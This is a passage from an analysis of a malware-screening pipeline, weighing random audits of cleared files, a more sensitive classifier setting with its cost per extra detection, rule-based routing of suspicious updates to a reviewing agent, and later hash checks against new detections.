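Checking a random sample of cleared files is a poor safeguard when malware is this rare. If the agent examined 1,000 of the nearly 990,000 files that the classifier had cleared, the chance of including at least one of the five missed files would be about 0.5%. If there were 50 missed files, the chance would be about 5%.

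The operator can instead set the classifier to flag more files. At the MalwareFormer rates used earlier, a recall of 98.58% and a false positive rate of 1.94%, the classifier would send about 19,500 files to the agent. With the same agent and people, the scanner would block about 82 malicious files instead of 79, and the total cost would rise to about $66,500. Each additional detection would cost about $9,500. That could be worth paying for software on a hospital's computers, but probably not for every download on a public registry. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers' rates come from different test sets.

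The operator could also send some files to the agent regardless of their score, such as an update that adds an installation script to a popular package. This would catch some attacks that look harmless to the classifier, and narrow rules would limit the cost.

Later evidence can reveal other misses. No antivirus engine flagged the Mac program on its first day, but eleven did ten days later. An operator that records the hash of each file it clears can check those hashes against new detections and outside reports. Some people will have run a missed program by then, but the operator can warn them and add the file to the classifier's training data.
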